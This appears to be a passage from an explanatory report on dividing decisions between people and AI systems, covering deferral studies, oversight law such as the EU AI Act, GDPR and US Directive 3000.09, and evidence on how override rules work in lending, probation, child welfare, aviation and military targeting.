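| People decide everything | One of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No AI estimate for each case | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

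Deferral did better than both the AI alone and people advised by the AI. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each case to a person or the AI, whichever of the two was better suited to it. Once the cases were sorted, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommends giving cases either to people or to AI, but rarely to a person assisted by AI, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's information better (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023).

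The fact-checkers' main mistake was trusting their own judgment too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this alone would have raised the accuracy of people advised by the AI by 1.7 of a possible 2.2 points. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was sure it was true than when it was undecided. The radiologists' main mistake, by contrast, was giving the AI's information too little weight. Officers might resemble either group, so a headquarters can't assume that a threshold based on amateurs will suit its staff.

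The best division of cases also changes as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, correctly judged 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. The researchers calculate that people working with Sol should decide 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and that their help would add only 0.4 percentage points to Sol's accuracy. Letting people decide every case with Sol's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, since nobody reran the experiment. Web search also gave Sol a source of information that only people had before.

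### Deferral in breast screening

An AI that decides only the cases it is confident about, and leaves the rest to a person, can improve on the person's results even when it is less accurate than the person overall. Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated this arrangement on more than 100,000 past examinations in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Working alone, the AI identified 2.6 percentage points less of the cancers than a radiologist did, and correctly cleared 2.0 points less of the healthy women. When the same AI handled only the 63% of examinations it was confident about and the radiologist read the rest, the share of cancers found was 2.6 points higher than for the radiologist alone, and the share of healthy women cleared was 1.0 point higher.

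*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared an examination it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists using it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the study provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial would, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

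The German radiologists could still read the examinations tagged as normal. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read them, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group. That count excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

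### Choosing which part of a case to send

A plan or a long document may need human judgment on only some points. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied how to choose those points, using reviews of scientific papers. They divided a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI scores all ten, and a person judges only a few. In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

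*β*² × *v*

where *v* is how much the person's judgment varies in ways that the AI's scores don't predict, and *β* is how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final result. A large disagreement between person and AI does not by itself make an aspect worth asking about. If planning software always overestimates fuel use by 10%, a logistics officer will disagree with it every time, but a simple correction fixes the problem. The staff's time is better spent on decoys if the software gives real and fake targets nearly the same score.

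The researchers tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, predicting each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the predictions were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgments on three aspects cut the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten. The three aspects the method picked were always evidence, originality and significance. When limited to two aspects, picking those with the largest expected disagreement did clearly worse than using the method's choice.

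Tan and colleagues had another language model extract the "human judgments" from old reviews instead of asking reviewers for them, and the scores to be predicted came from the same reviews, so they call their results likely optimistic. In a stricter check, they used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores. Judgments on three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten. The experiment measured how well a few judgments can substitute for a full review, so it cannot show whether the resulting decisions would be better.

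The method never chose ethics as a subject for a person to judge, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. The researchers recommend *protecting* such subjects, so that a person always judges them regardless of the formula's result. For a strike plan, a headquarters could protect the check for civilians near the target, because the formula would give a low value to a danger that rarely appears in past cases.

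### When the sorting goes wrong

In the 1,000-case example, the AI makes 26 errors in the cases it keeps, and no person sees them. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random sample of cases a full human review. Suppose staff check 50 of the 600 most confident cases. If the AI is still right 99% of the time, the sample will usually contain at most one error. If its accuracy has dropped to 90%, the sample will contain about five. But a checker who is right only 85% of the time would wrongly reject about seven of the 50 even if the AI had made no mistakes. The checkers therefore need more time, better sources or knowledge of how the case turned out.

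A threshold can also become outdated or fail in a new setting. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimates that calling back every woman with the AI's top score, without adjusting the threshold, would produce two to four times the normal number of callbacks. For gradual changes, Agarwal and colleagues suggest recalibrating the AI against recent cases with known answers. If accuracy in the example's top group fell from 99% to 80%, the person would judge those 600 cases better than the AI, though the software might still report 99% confidence. After a sudden change, such as the enemy's first use of a new decoy, there are no recent cases to learn from. If it has the staff, a headquarters could send every case of the affected type to people until it has enough results to set a new threshold.

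An adversary may try to keep its deceptions away from human reviewers. Tan and colleagues warn that authors could write papers to score well on the aspects that only the AI judges. An adversary who knew the threshold could likewise build decoys that the software identifies with high confidence. Checking cases at random helps because the adversary cannot predict which ones people will see. If people check one confident case in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 decoys reaches a person is 88%. The check has to come before the strike, and it should use a different source from the software's, or the decoy may fool the person too. An adversary could also flood the staff with ambiguous contacts to use up its review time. The staff can prepare by deciding which cases to drop first.

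People who see only difficult cases may lose their sense of what is normal. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. These radiologists caught 81% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who first read the same images in ordinary screening had caught 61% and cleared 98%. The groups also differed in other ways; for example, the original radiologists could see the patients' biopsy history. An intelligence officer who sees only suspicious vehicles may likewise start to see threats in ordinary ones.

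It makes sense for radiologists to suspect cancer more quickly when half the patients have it, but these radiologists had to guess the proportion. Agarwal and colleagues told their fact-checkers what share of the statements sent to them was true. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues advise hospitals to monitor detection and false-alarm rates closely after introducing AI. A headquarters could do both, and could also mix the randomly chosen confident cases into the officer's queue unmarked, so that the officer keeps seeing ordinary vehicles.

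## What law and military policy require

The law does not always allow the most accurate division of cases between people and software. For example, a bank may have to give rejected applicants a way to reach a person, even if its credit model performs better without loan officers. European law sets such duties for civilian uses of AI, while US military policy requires human judgment over the use of force but does not specify how much. Neither includes an override rule that a manager or commander could give to staff, so each organisation has to write its own within these limits.

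### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. It distinguishes the *provider*, which supplies a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. These measures must enable the system's overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

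Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. They need more than an overall accuracy figure to do this. For example, a loan officer needs to know if a credit model was trained on data from few self-employed applicants, because its advice about them deserves more doubt.

They must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article does not mention algorithm aversion, and training against only one of the two can backfire, as it did for the imaginary officer.

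They must be able to interpret the output correctly, which includes knowing whether the system's stated confidence is calibrated.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article doesn't require a person to read every output, so an organisation could apparently let the AI's confident answers stand unread and have people decide only the cases it defers to them. But a system that prevented anyone from reversing those confident answers would be hard to reconcile with the text.

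Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A hiring tool can just stop ranking people, but software that balances a power grid might cause a blackout if it stopped abruptly, so its provider has to plan what happens after someone presses the button.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk whose manager punishes every override arguably lacks that authority, even if the manual allows overrides.

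The strictest provision covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each person therefore has a stop-only override, the power to block the action, though a second check adds little if that person merely copies the first. EU or national law can lift the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

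### When the AI Act applies, and to whom

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. That date applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, Leaseurope reports.

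Most command staffs fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies even if a civilian company supplies the software, but it ends if the use changes. An army that lent its planning tool to a civilian flood-relief agency, for example, could bring the tool within the Act. A headquarters can still use the five abilities listed in Article 14 as a checklist. To meet the one about safe halting, it would have to decide what should happen to a half-executed plan when somebody stops it.

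### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

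Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by calling the software's output a recommendation and having an employee sign it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, who then asked the agency for more information about how it had reached the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost every case where the score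 was too low. The Court also found that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's step counted as a decision, because the bank generally could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

A person's formal right to override therefore doesn't settle whether the person or the software decides. A log with almost no overrides could be some evidence that the software does, although the Court set no percentage. This gives banks a reason to push staff to override more often, so that they look independent. But good reviewers rarely reject the output of a very accurate model, so the push would mostly add false overrides. A record of what the reviewer examined besides the score would be better evidence of real review.

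In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in the same package as the AI Act amendments. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR proposals were still being negotiated after the AI amendments had become law. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, including national security, so Article 22 would not normally apply to a military targeting decision.

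### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its latest public version (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define this phrase, even in its glossary. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies by weapon and situation.

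Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the required human judgment can come well before a weapon fires. The directive calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if a person selects the specific targets it engages and *autonomous* otherwise. A commander who sets the area, time and type of target for an autonomous weapon may have exercised appropriate judgment without seeing the vehicle it hits.

The directive therefore doesn't generally guarantee an override at the moment of attack. Among autonomous weapons, only the on-the-loop class, which it calls "operator-supervised", must have one, and operators must be able to use it before the weapon causes unacceptable damage. More generally, the directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or request more input from the operator.

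Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them. At the second review, they check that tests have shown the controls, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment. This goes further than Article 14 requires, but the directive sets no minimum for how many wrong engagements operators must catch and no limit on how many right ones they may stop. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks that leave little time to respond. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

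For a command staff, the directive's larger gap is that it excludes systems that are not weapons. It probably doesn't cover software that ranks strike plans, even though the ranking can influence which targets an operator selects. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole AI "kill chain", including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system.

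Other Pentagon guidance covers more software but has less force. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to represent the rest. The division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, so staff who want help with an override rule may struggle to get it.

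Allied governments use different wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". Control sounds more demanding than judgment, because the commander who launched the autonomous weapon above exercised judgment but may have had no control after the launch.

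### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition if a person only watches it and can stop it, because the definition doesn't require approval in advance. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which their personnel depend without the government's knowledge and approval.

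The deadline for updating the directive was 3 September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing in late July what the update should change. No new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have updated the directive without publishing it. It has continued to issue other guidance on autonomy, including a 30 November memo that set deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

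According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine is the official procedure for deciding what US forces attack. A new chapter contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide any.

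If an AI system initiates an action while a person monitors it, the person is "on the loop", and an override rule written for recommendations no longer fits. The rule would need to specify how long the person has to object, what happens if the connection fails, and whether the person can choose a different action or only stop the one the AI initiated.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter describes future ones. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical, and drawing up the shortlist that limits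 an officer's choice of targets might not be one of them.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites an official who said that under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. The 2023 directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and it explicitly covers weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input. The official's claim is true only if activating the weapon counts as being in the loop.

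Congress may put some of this into law. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase to planning software but still leave it undefined. In mid-November, House and Senate staff were negotiating a compromise between their two bills, which expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Defense Readout*).

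### Can people do what the rules expect?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people mostly cannot do so reliably. The policies may do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool and to blame the front-line employee when the tool fails. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

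The mid-Atlantic bail study and the car-parts studies support much of this, though some of the judges overrode well and the child-welfare workers showed some skill at spotting bad scores. These results undermine any rule that assumes reviewers are capable, but they don't show that oversight must fail.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. A headquarters could gather that evidence by having staff judge a mixture of sound and faulty AI plans, a test that DASH-3 lacked. Public approval is harder when the software is secret, so a congressional committee or an independent inspector would probably have to stand in for the public.

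Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that effective oversight requires overseers to have enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A C-RAM operator who has no time to check the target lacks access to the relevant facts, even if he or she can stop the gun. Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should expect overseers to fail and should limit the damage, for example by requiring them to give reasons and by having groups make decisions. The directive's senior reviews are an institutional check of this sort, but they cover a weapon before its use, not the decisions people later make with it.

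Human review can also be useful when reviewers are poor at spotting errors, because the person affected may have information the reviewer lacks. Article 22 lets a person contest a decision, so a rejected borrower who knows that the debt on file belongs to somebody with the same name can say so. The people a strike plan would affect have no chance to contest it, so any fact in their favour has to come from the staff.

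The table sets out how much each text leaves open for whoever writes the override rule.

| Text and status | What it demands | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028; excludes purely military systems) | Overseers who can understand, interpret, override and stop the system, and who stay aware of automation bias; two people to confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | Which staff may override, on what grounds and how quickly; how many outputs they review |
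| GDPR, Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling (applies now) | No significant decision about a person by software alone, outside the exceptions; a score counts as a decision if others draw strongly on it | Who reviews a contested case, and how to show that the review is real |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Weapons that allow appropriate human judgment; trained operators and clear controls; senior review of some autonomous weapons | What level of judgment is appropriate; how staffs treat recommendations from planning software |
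| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | An updated directive; AI that people can monitor and correct | Whether a person approves an action beforehand or steps in afterwards |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026, unpublished) | Commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing; caution about relying on AI | When AI may start an action, and how long a monitor has to stop it |

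## Writing the override rule

Law and military policy leave at least seven choices to whoever writes an override rule: who may override, whether they may replace an action or only stop it, which grounds count, what people must record, who else must agree, what happens when time runs out, and whether to cap the number of overrides. Banks, probation offices and a child-welfare agency have made these choices for years, and researchers have measured some of the results. Civil aviation, by contrast, has a rule that forbids most overrides.

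### Who may override

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, has given them a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years.

A score of 18 or more presets the decision to "investigate" if any child in the household is under 16 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A score of 12 or less presets it to "do not investigate" if every child is at least seven. Supervisors may override either preset and regularly do. In the remaining cases, the screener sees the score without a preset decision.

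Giving supervisors the power to override can make decisions more consistent. Before the county had the tool, its staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But the screener took the call and may have heard something that isn't in any database. A rule can make use of both people by letting the screener request an override and the supervisor, who has a wider view, decide whether to approve it.

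Personal interests also matter. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers approved at a Chinese small-business lender. An AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the case to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

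The researchers estimated that a loan officer's decision added profit worth about 0.2% of the amount lent, on average, compared with the AI's version of the same loan. Officers added less when they came from the borrower's home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when the employee who prepared the application worked in a remote area that was hard to monitor. Each of these conditions lowered the officer's contribution by roughly 0.6% to 1% of the amount lent, which is more than the average gain. A military headquarters could similarly take an override decision away from an officer whose own unit asked for the strike.

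It may also help to limit who sees the recommendation. Tian Lu of Arizona State University summarises an experiment in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, though the full paper is still in preparation. A Chinese environmental-technology firm gave AI purchasing advice either to its buyers or only to their managers. Buyers who saw the advice made less effort, and costs rose. When only the managers saw it, buyers worked harder, partly because their managers monitored them more closely. These results are another reason for military planners to draft their own plan before they see the software's.

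### Stopping or replacing

Many lenders set a cut-off credit score and normally lend to applicants at or above it and refuse those below. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a US bank regulator's guide for examiners with text dating from 2007, distinguishes two kinds of override. In a *low-side override*, the bank approves an applicant whom the system would refuse. In a *high-side override*, it refuses one whom the system would approve.

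A high-side override works much like a stop-only override, because the bank doesn't lend. If the refusal was a mistake, the bank loses the profit on one customer. A mistaken low-side override can lose the bank the whole loan. A bank that considered only these losses would let more of its staff make high-side overrides than low-side ones, though a refused applicant would weigh the two mistakes differently.

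The Chinese loan officers had much wider powers, since they could replace every term of the loan. On average, they approved credit lines 27% larger than the AI recommended, lowered the interest rate from 18.2% to 14.5%, and lengthened the loan from 17 months to about 25. Chen and colleagues estimate that these changes raised the average profit per loan from 12,109 to 13,153 yuan, or 9%. But the changes made about 43% of the loans less profitable, and the worst losses were larger than the best gains.

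Some of the extra profit came from lending more. Profit per yuan of approved credit was lower under the officers' terms, at about 8.1%, than under the AI's, at 9.5%. These comparisons are estimates, because nobody observed how borrowers would have behaved under the AI's terms. A staff that replaces a four-aircraft plan with a six-aircraft one may also get better results because it uses more aircraft, so a fair comparison has to count the resources each plan would use up.

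Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta with lenders who let business customers pay later. All the lenders saw a machine's recommendations, and half had extra freedom to depart from them. Those with more freedom reduced their credit risk more, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom the software probably had less information. The power to replace a recommendation therefore seems most useful where the software has little information and the person can find out more. Stopping a plan takes less knowledge than replacing it, so a rule can give more people the power to stop one.

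### Which grounds count

The FDIC sorts credit overrides by their grounds. An *informational* override relies on a fact the scoring left out. A *policy* override follows a special rule management has made for certain applications. An *intuitional* override relies on judgment alone. In the planning cell, the three grounds might be a pilot's report of cloud, a standing order to recheck any target near a hospital, and a feeling that the plan looks wrong.

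US federal probation officers supervise people who are on probation or have left prison. A tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) scores each person on 15 factors and assigns one of four risk levels. The listed grounds for overriding that level were a sex offence, persistent violence, severe mental illness, or youth combined with an extensive criminal record. Officers could also use their own judgment to override it for other reasons if they wrote a full justification. A supervisor had to approve every override.

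*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 cases and found that officers had overridden the risk level in 10.6% of them, nearly always to raise it. The paper also compared how well the original and changed levels predicted arrests over the next two years. The table uses the same measure of accuracy as the review of bail tools, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

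| Ground for the override | People | Accuracy of original level | Accuracy after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence (listed) | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other listed grounds | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's own judgment | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Overrides based on the listed ground of a sex offence did far more damage than those based on the officers' own judgment. Officers moved 93% of the people in this group to the highest level, so the level gave almost no indication of who among them was likely to be arrested. Federal policy now requires officers to complete a thorough background investigation before they set the supervision level in such cases. Listed grounds work better when they prompt a second look than when they dictate a conclusion. For example, a target's closeness to a hospital should prompt a check of the weapon and the timing,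 but it does not establish that the software was wrong.

More than half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides concerned factors the PCRA had already measured. The most common was drug or alcohol abuse, at 25%. Amin and colleagues call this double-counting correlation neglect. Another 9% of the overrides cited electronic monitoring of a person's location, which makes more work for the officer but does not mean the person is more dangerous.

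Officers supervise people more closely after raising their risk level, which may prevent some arrests and make a sound override look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because 15% of the overridden group were arrested, whether grouped by original or changed risk level. But both figures describe the same people, so they could not have differed.

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten's *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016) found that people whose risk level officers had overridden were arrested about as often as others with the same original level. Either the officers' reasons did little to predict arrest, or closer supervision offset the extra risk. Several studies of other risk tools in Canada and Ohio also found that predictions were less accurate after overrides, although the drop in Ohio was not statistically significant.

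The evidence on double-counting is cleaner at the Chinese lender because Chen and colleagues compared two sets of terms for the same loan. Officers added more profit when their notes contained information hard to put into a database, such as the borrower's business prospects, help from family, or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they asked for financial facts that the AI had already processed. A useful rule would therefore require officers to check whether the AI already has a fact before using it to justify an override.

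People can also find good grounds for an override in the software's own output. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports that in the loan experiment mentioned earlier, contradictions between the algorithm's signals helped evaluators override it at the right time. The evaluators had made their own decision before they saw the recommendation. A contradiction might arise, for example, if the model counted a shop's steady sales in its favour but also marked its income as unstable.

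Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm because they weighed the evidence differently, but those disagreements did not improve decisions. Preferring another plan is therefore a poor reason by itself to override a recommendation. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that a fairly small number of corrections produced the gains and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The main benefit was that evaluators refused fewer good borrowers, without a significant rise in bad loans.

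An experienced officer may sense a real problem before they can explain it. The rule can let the officer pause a plan on a hunch for a few minutes to look for evidence, but not replace the plan on a hunch alone.

### What to record

Banks count low-side and high-side overrides separately. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approved, and the high-side rate is the share at or above it whom the bank refused. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants are at or above the cut-off and 300 are below, and the bank refuses 35 of the 700 and approves 60 of the 300. The overall override rate is 9.5%, but the high-side rate is 5% and the low-side rate is 20%. The staff are much more willing to relax the standard than to tighten it, which the overall rate alone doesn't show.

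The FDIC also expects banks to compare loans made as exceptions with ordinary ones. Lenders often attach a code to each exception and keep it even after the condition that caused the exception has gone. Deleting the code when a borrower's finances improved would make exceptions as a group look worse than they were. The OCC, which regulates national banks in the United States, also told banks in a 1997 bulletin to review how their overrides performed.

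Codes alone may not satisfy the people who fill them in. About a third of the discretionary probation overrides cited reasons that fit a listed ground, so the officer could have ticked a box. Many officers wrote long accounts instead, and Cohen and colleagues suggest they felt that a box restricted their professional judgment. A short code followed by one line of free text would let headquarters count the reasons and still let officers explain them.

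The free text should state a fact that somebody can check later, rather than a general judgement such as "plan too risky". If the log contains "cloud below 3,000 metres over the target at 14:00, from returning pilot", a reviewer can check the claim against weather records even though the strike never took place.

It also helps to record the person's own choice before they see the recommendation, as the loan evaluators did. Otherwise, when an officer accepts the software's plan, no one can tell from the log whether the officer agreed with it from the start or gave up a better one.

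Organisations should be careful about using these records to judge staff. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began assessing officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Afterwards, the officers' private information added more value, and personal ties and pressure to approve loans did less harm. But the harm from algorithm aversion and tiredness grew.

### Who must agree

In the early version of the Allegheny rule, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a high risk score. A technical fault sometimes made the database return zeros in place of true values, so the tool showed some wrong scores. This created an unplanned test, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction to find out how staff responded.

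Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, so they overrode 34%. Among cases that correct data would not have flagged, they overrode 43%. The need for approval had not prevented all of these overrides, but staff still accepted most of the mistaken flags. (A flag counts as mistaken here because the inputs were wrong. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.)

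Staff were better at noticing danger that the tool had missed. Of the cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores should have been higher went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest two reasons for this success. Screeners had heard the call and could look up the correct information in the original records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners trained with the tool from the start might do worse. A staff officer who sees only the software's summary could not catch this kind of fault, so anyone with the power to override should also have access to the source reports.

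Requiring a supervisor's approval can discourage sound overrides. In interviews by Kawakami and other researchers, cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Approval is also a weak filter. Supervisors approved all the probation overrides, and a supervisor who reads the officer's reasons is not judging the case independently.

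It therefore makes sense to require approval mainly where a mistake would be hard to undo. Under the early Allegheny rule, a screener could investigate a low-scoring family without approval but needed it to dismiss a high-scoring one. The equivalent rule for a strike would let officers hold a plan without permission but require the commander's agreement to go ahead despite an unresolved objection.

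### What happens when time runs out

Every override rule needs a default, the outcome that stands if nobody decides in time. Allegheny's software fills in a default for the highest and lowest scores. For a planned strike, the natural default is to wait, because the target will often still be there in an hour and nobody can reverse a strike. Waiting would not help against a rocket already in flight.

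Civil aviation has a strict rule for emergencies that last only seconds. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. An air traffic controller told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew overrode TCAS and followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

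German accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the airliner's crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, has since made explicit that pilots must immediately follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if it contradicts the controller's, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller may not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

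This rule makes sense even if TCAS is sometimes wrong, because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who overrides the instruction may steer into the path of a pilot who is obeying theirs. TCAS also updates about once a second, faster than a controller's radar, and the controller often cannot see which instruction the pilots have received. The instruction usually comes less than 40 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, which leaves no time for discussion.

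Pilots may depart from a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, a collision with the ground or a dangerous change in wind take priority over TCAS. Seeing another aircraft is not a safe reason to ignore the instruction, because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered it.

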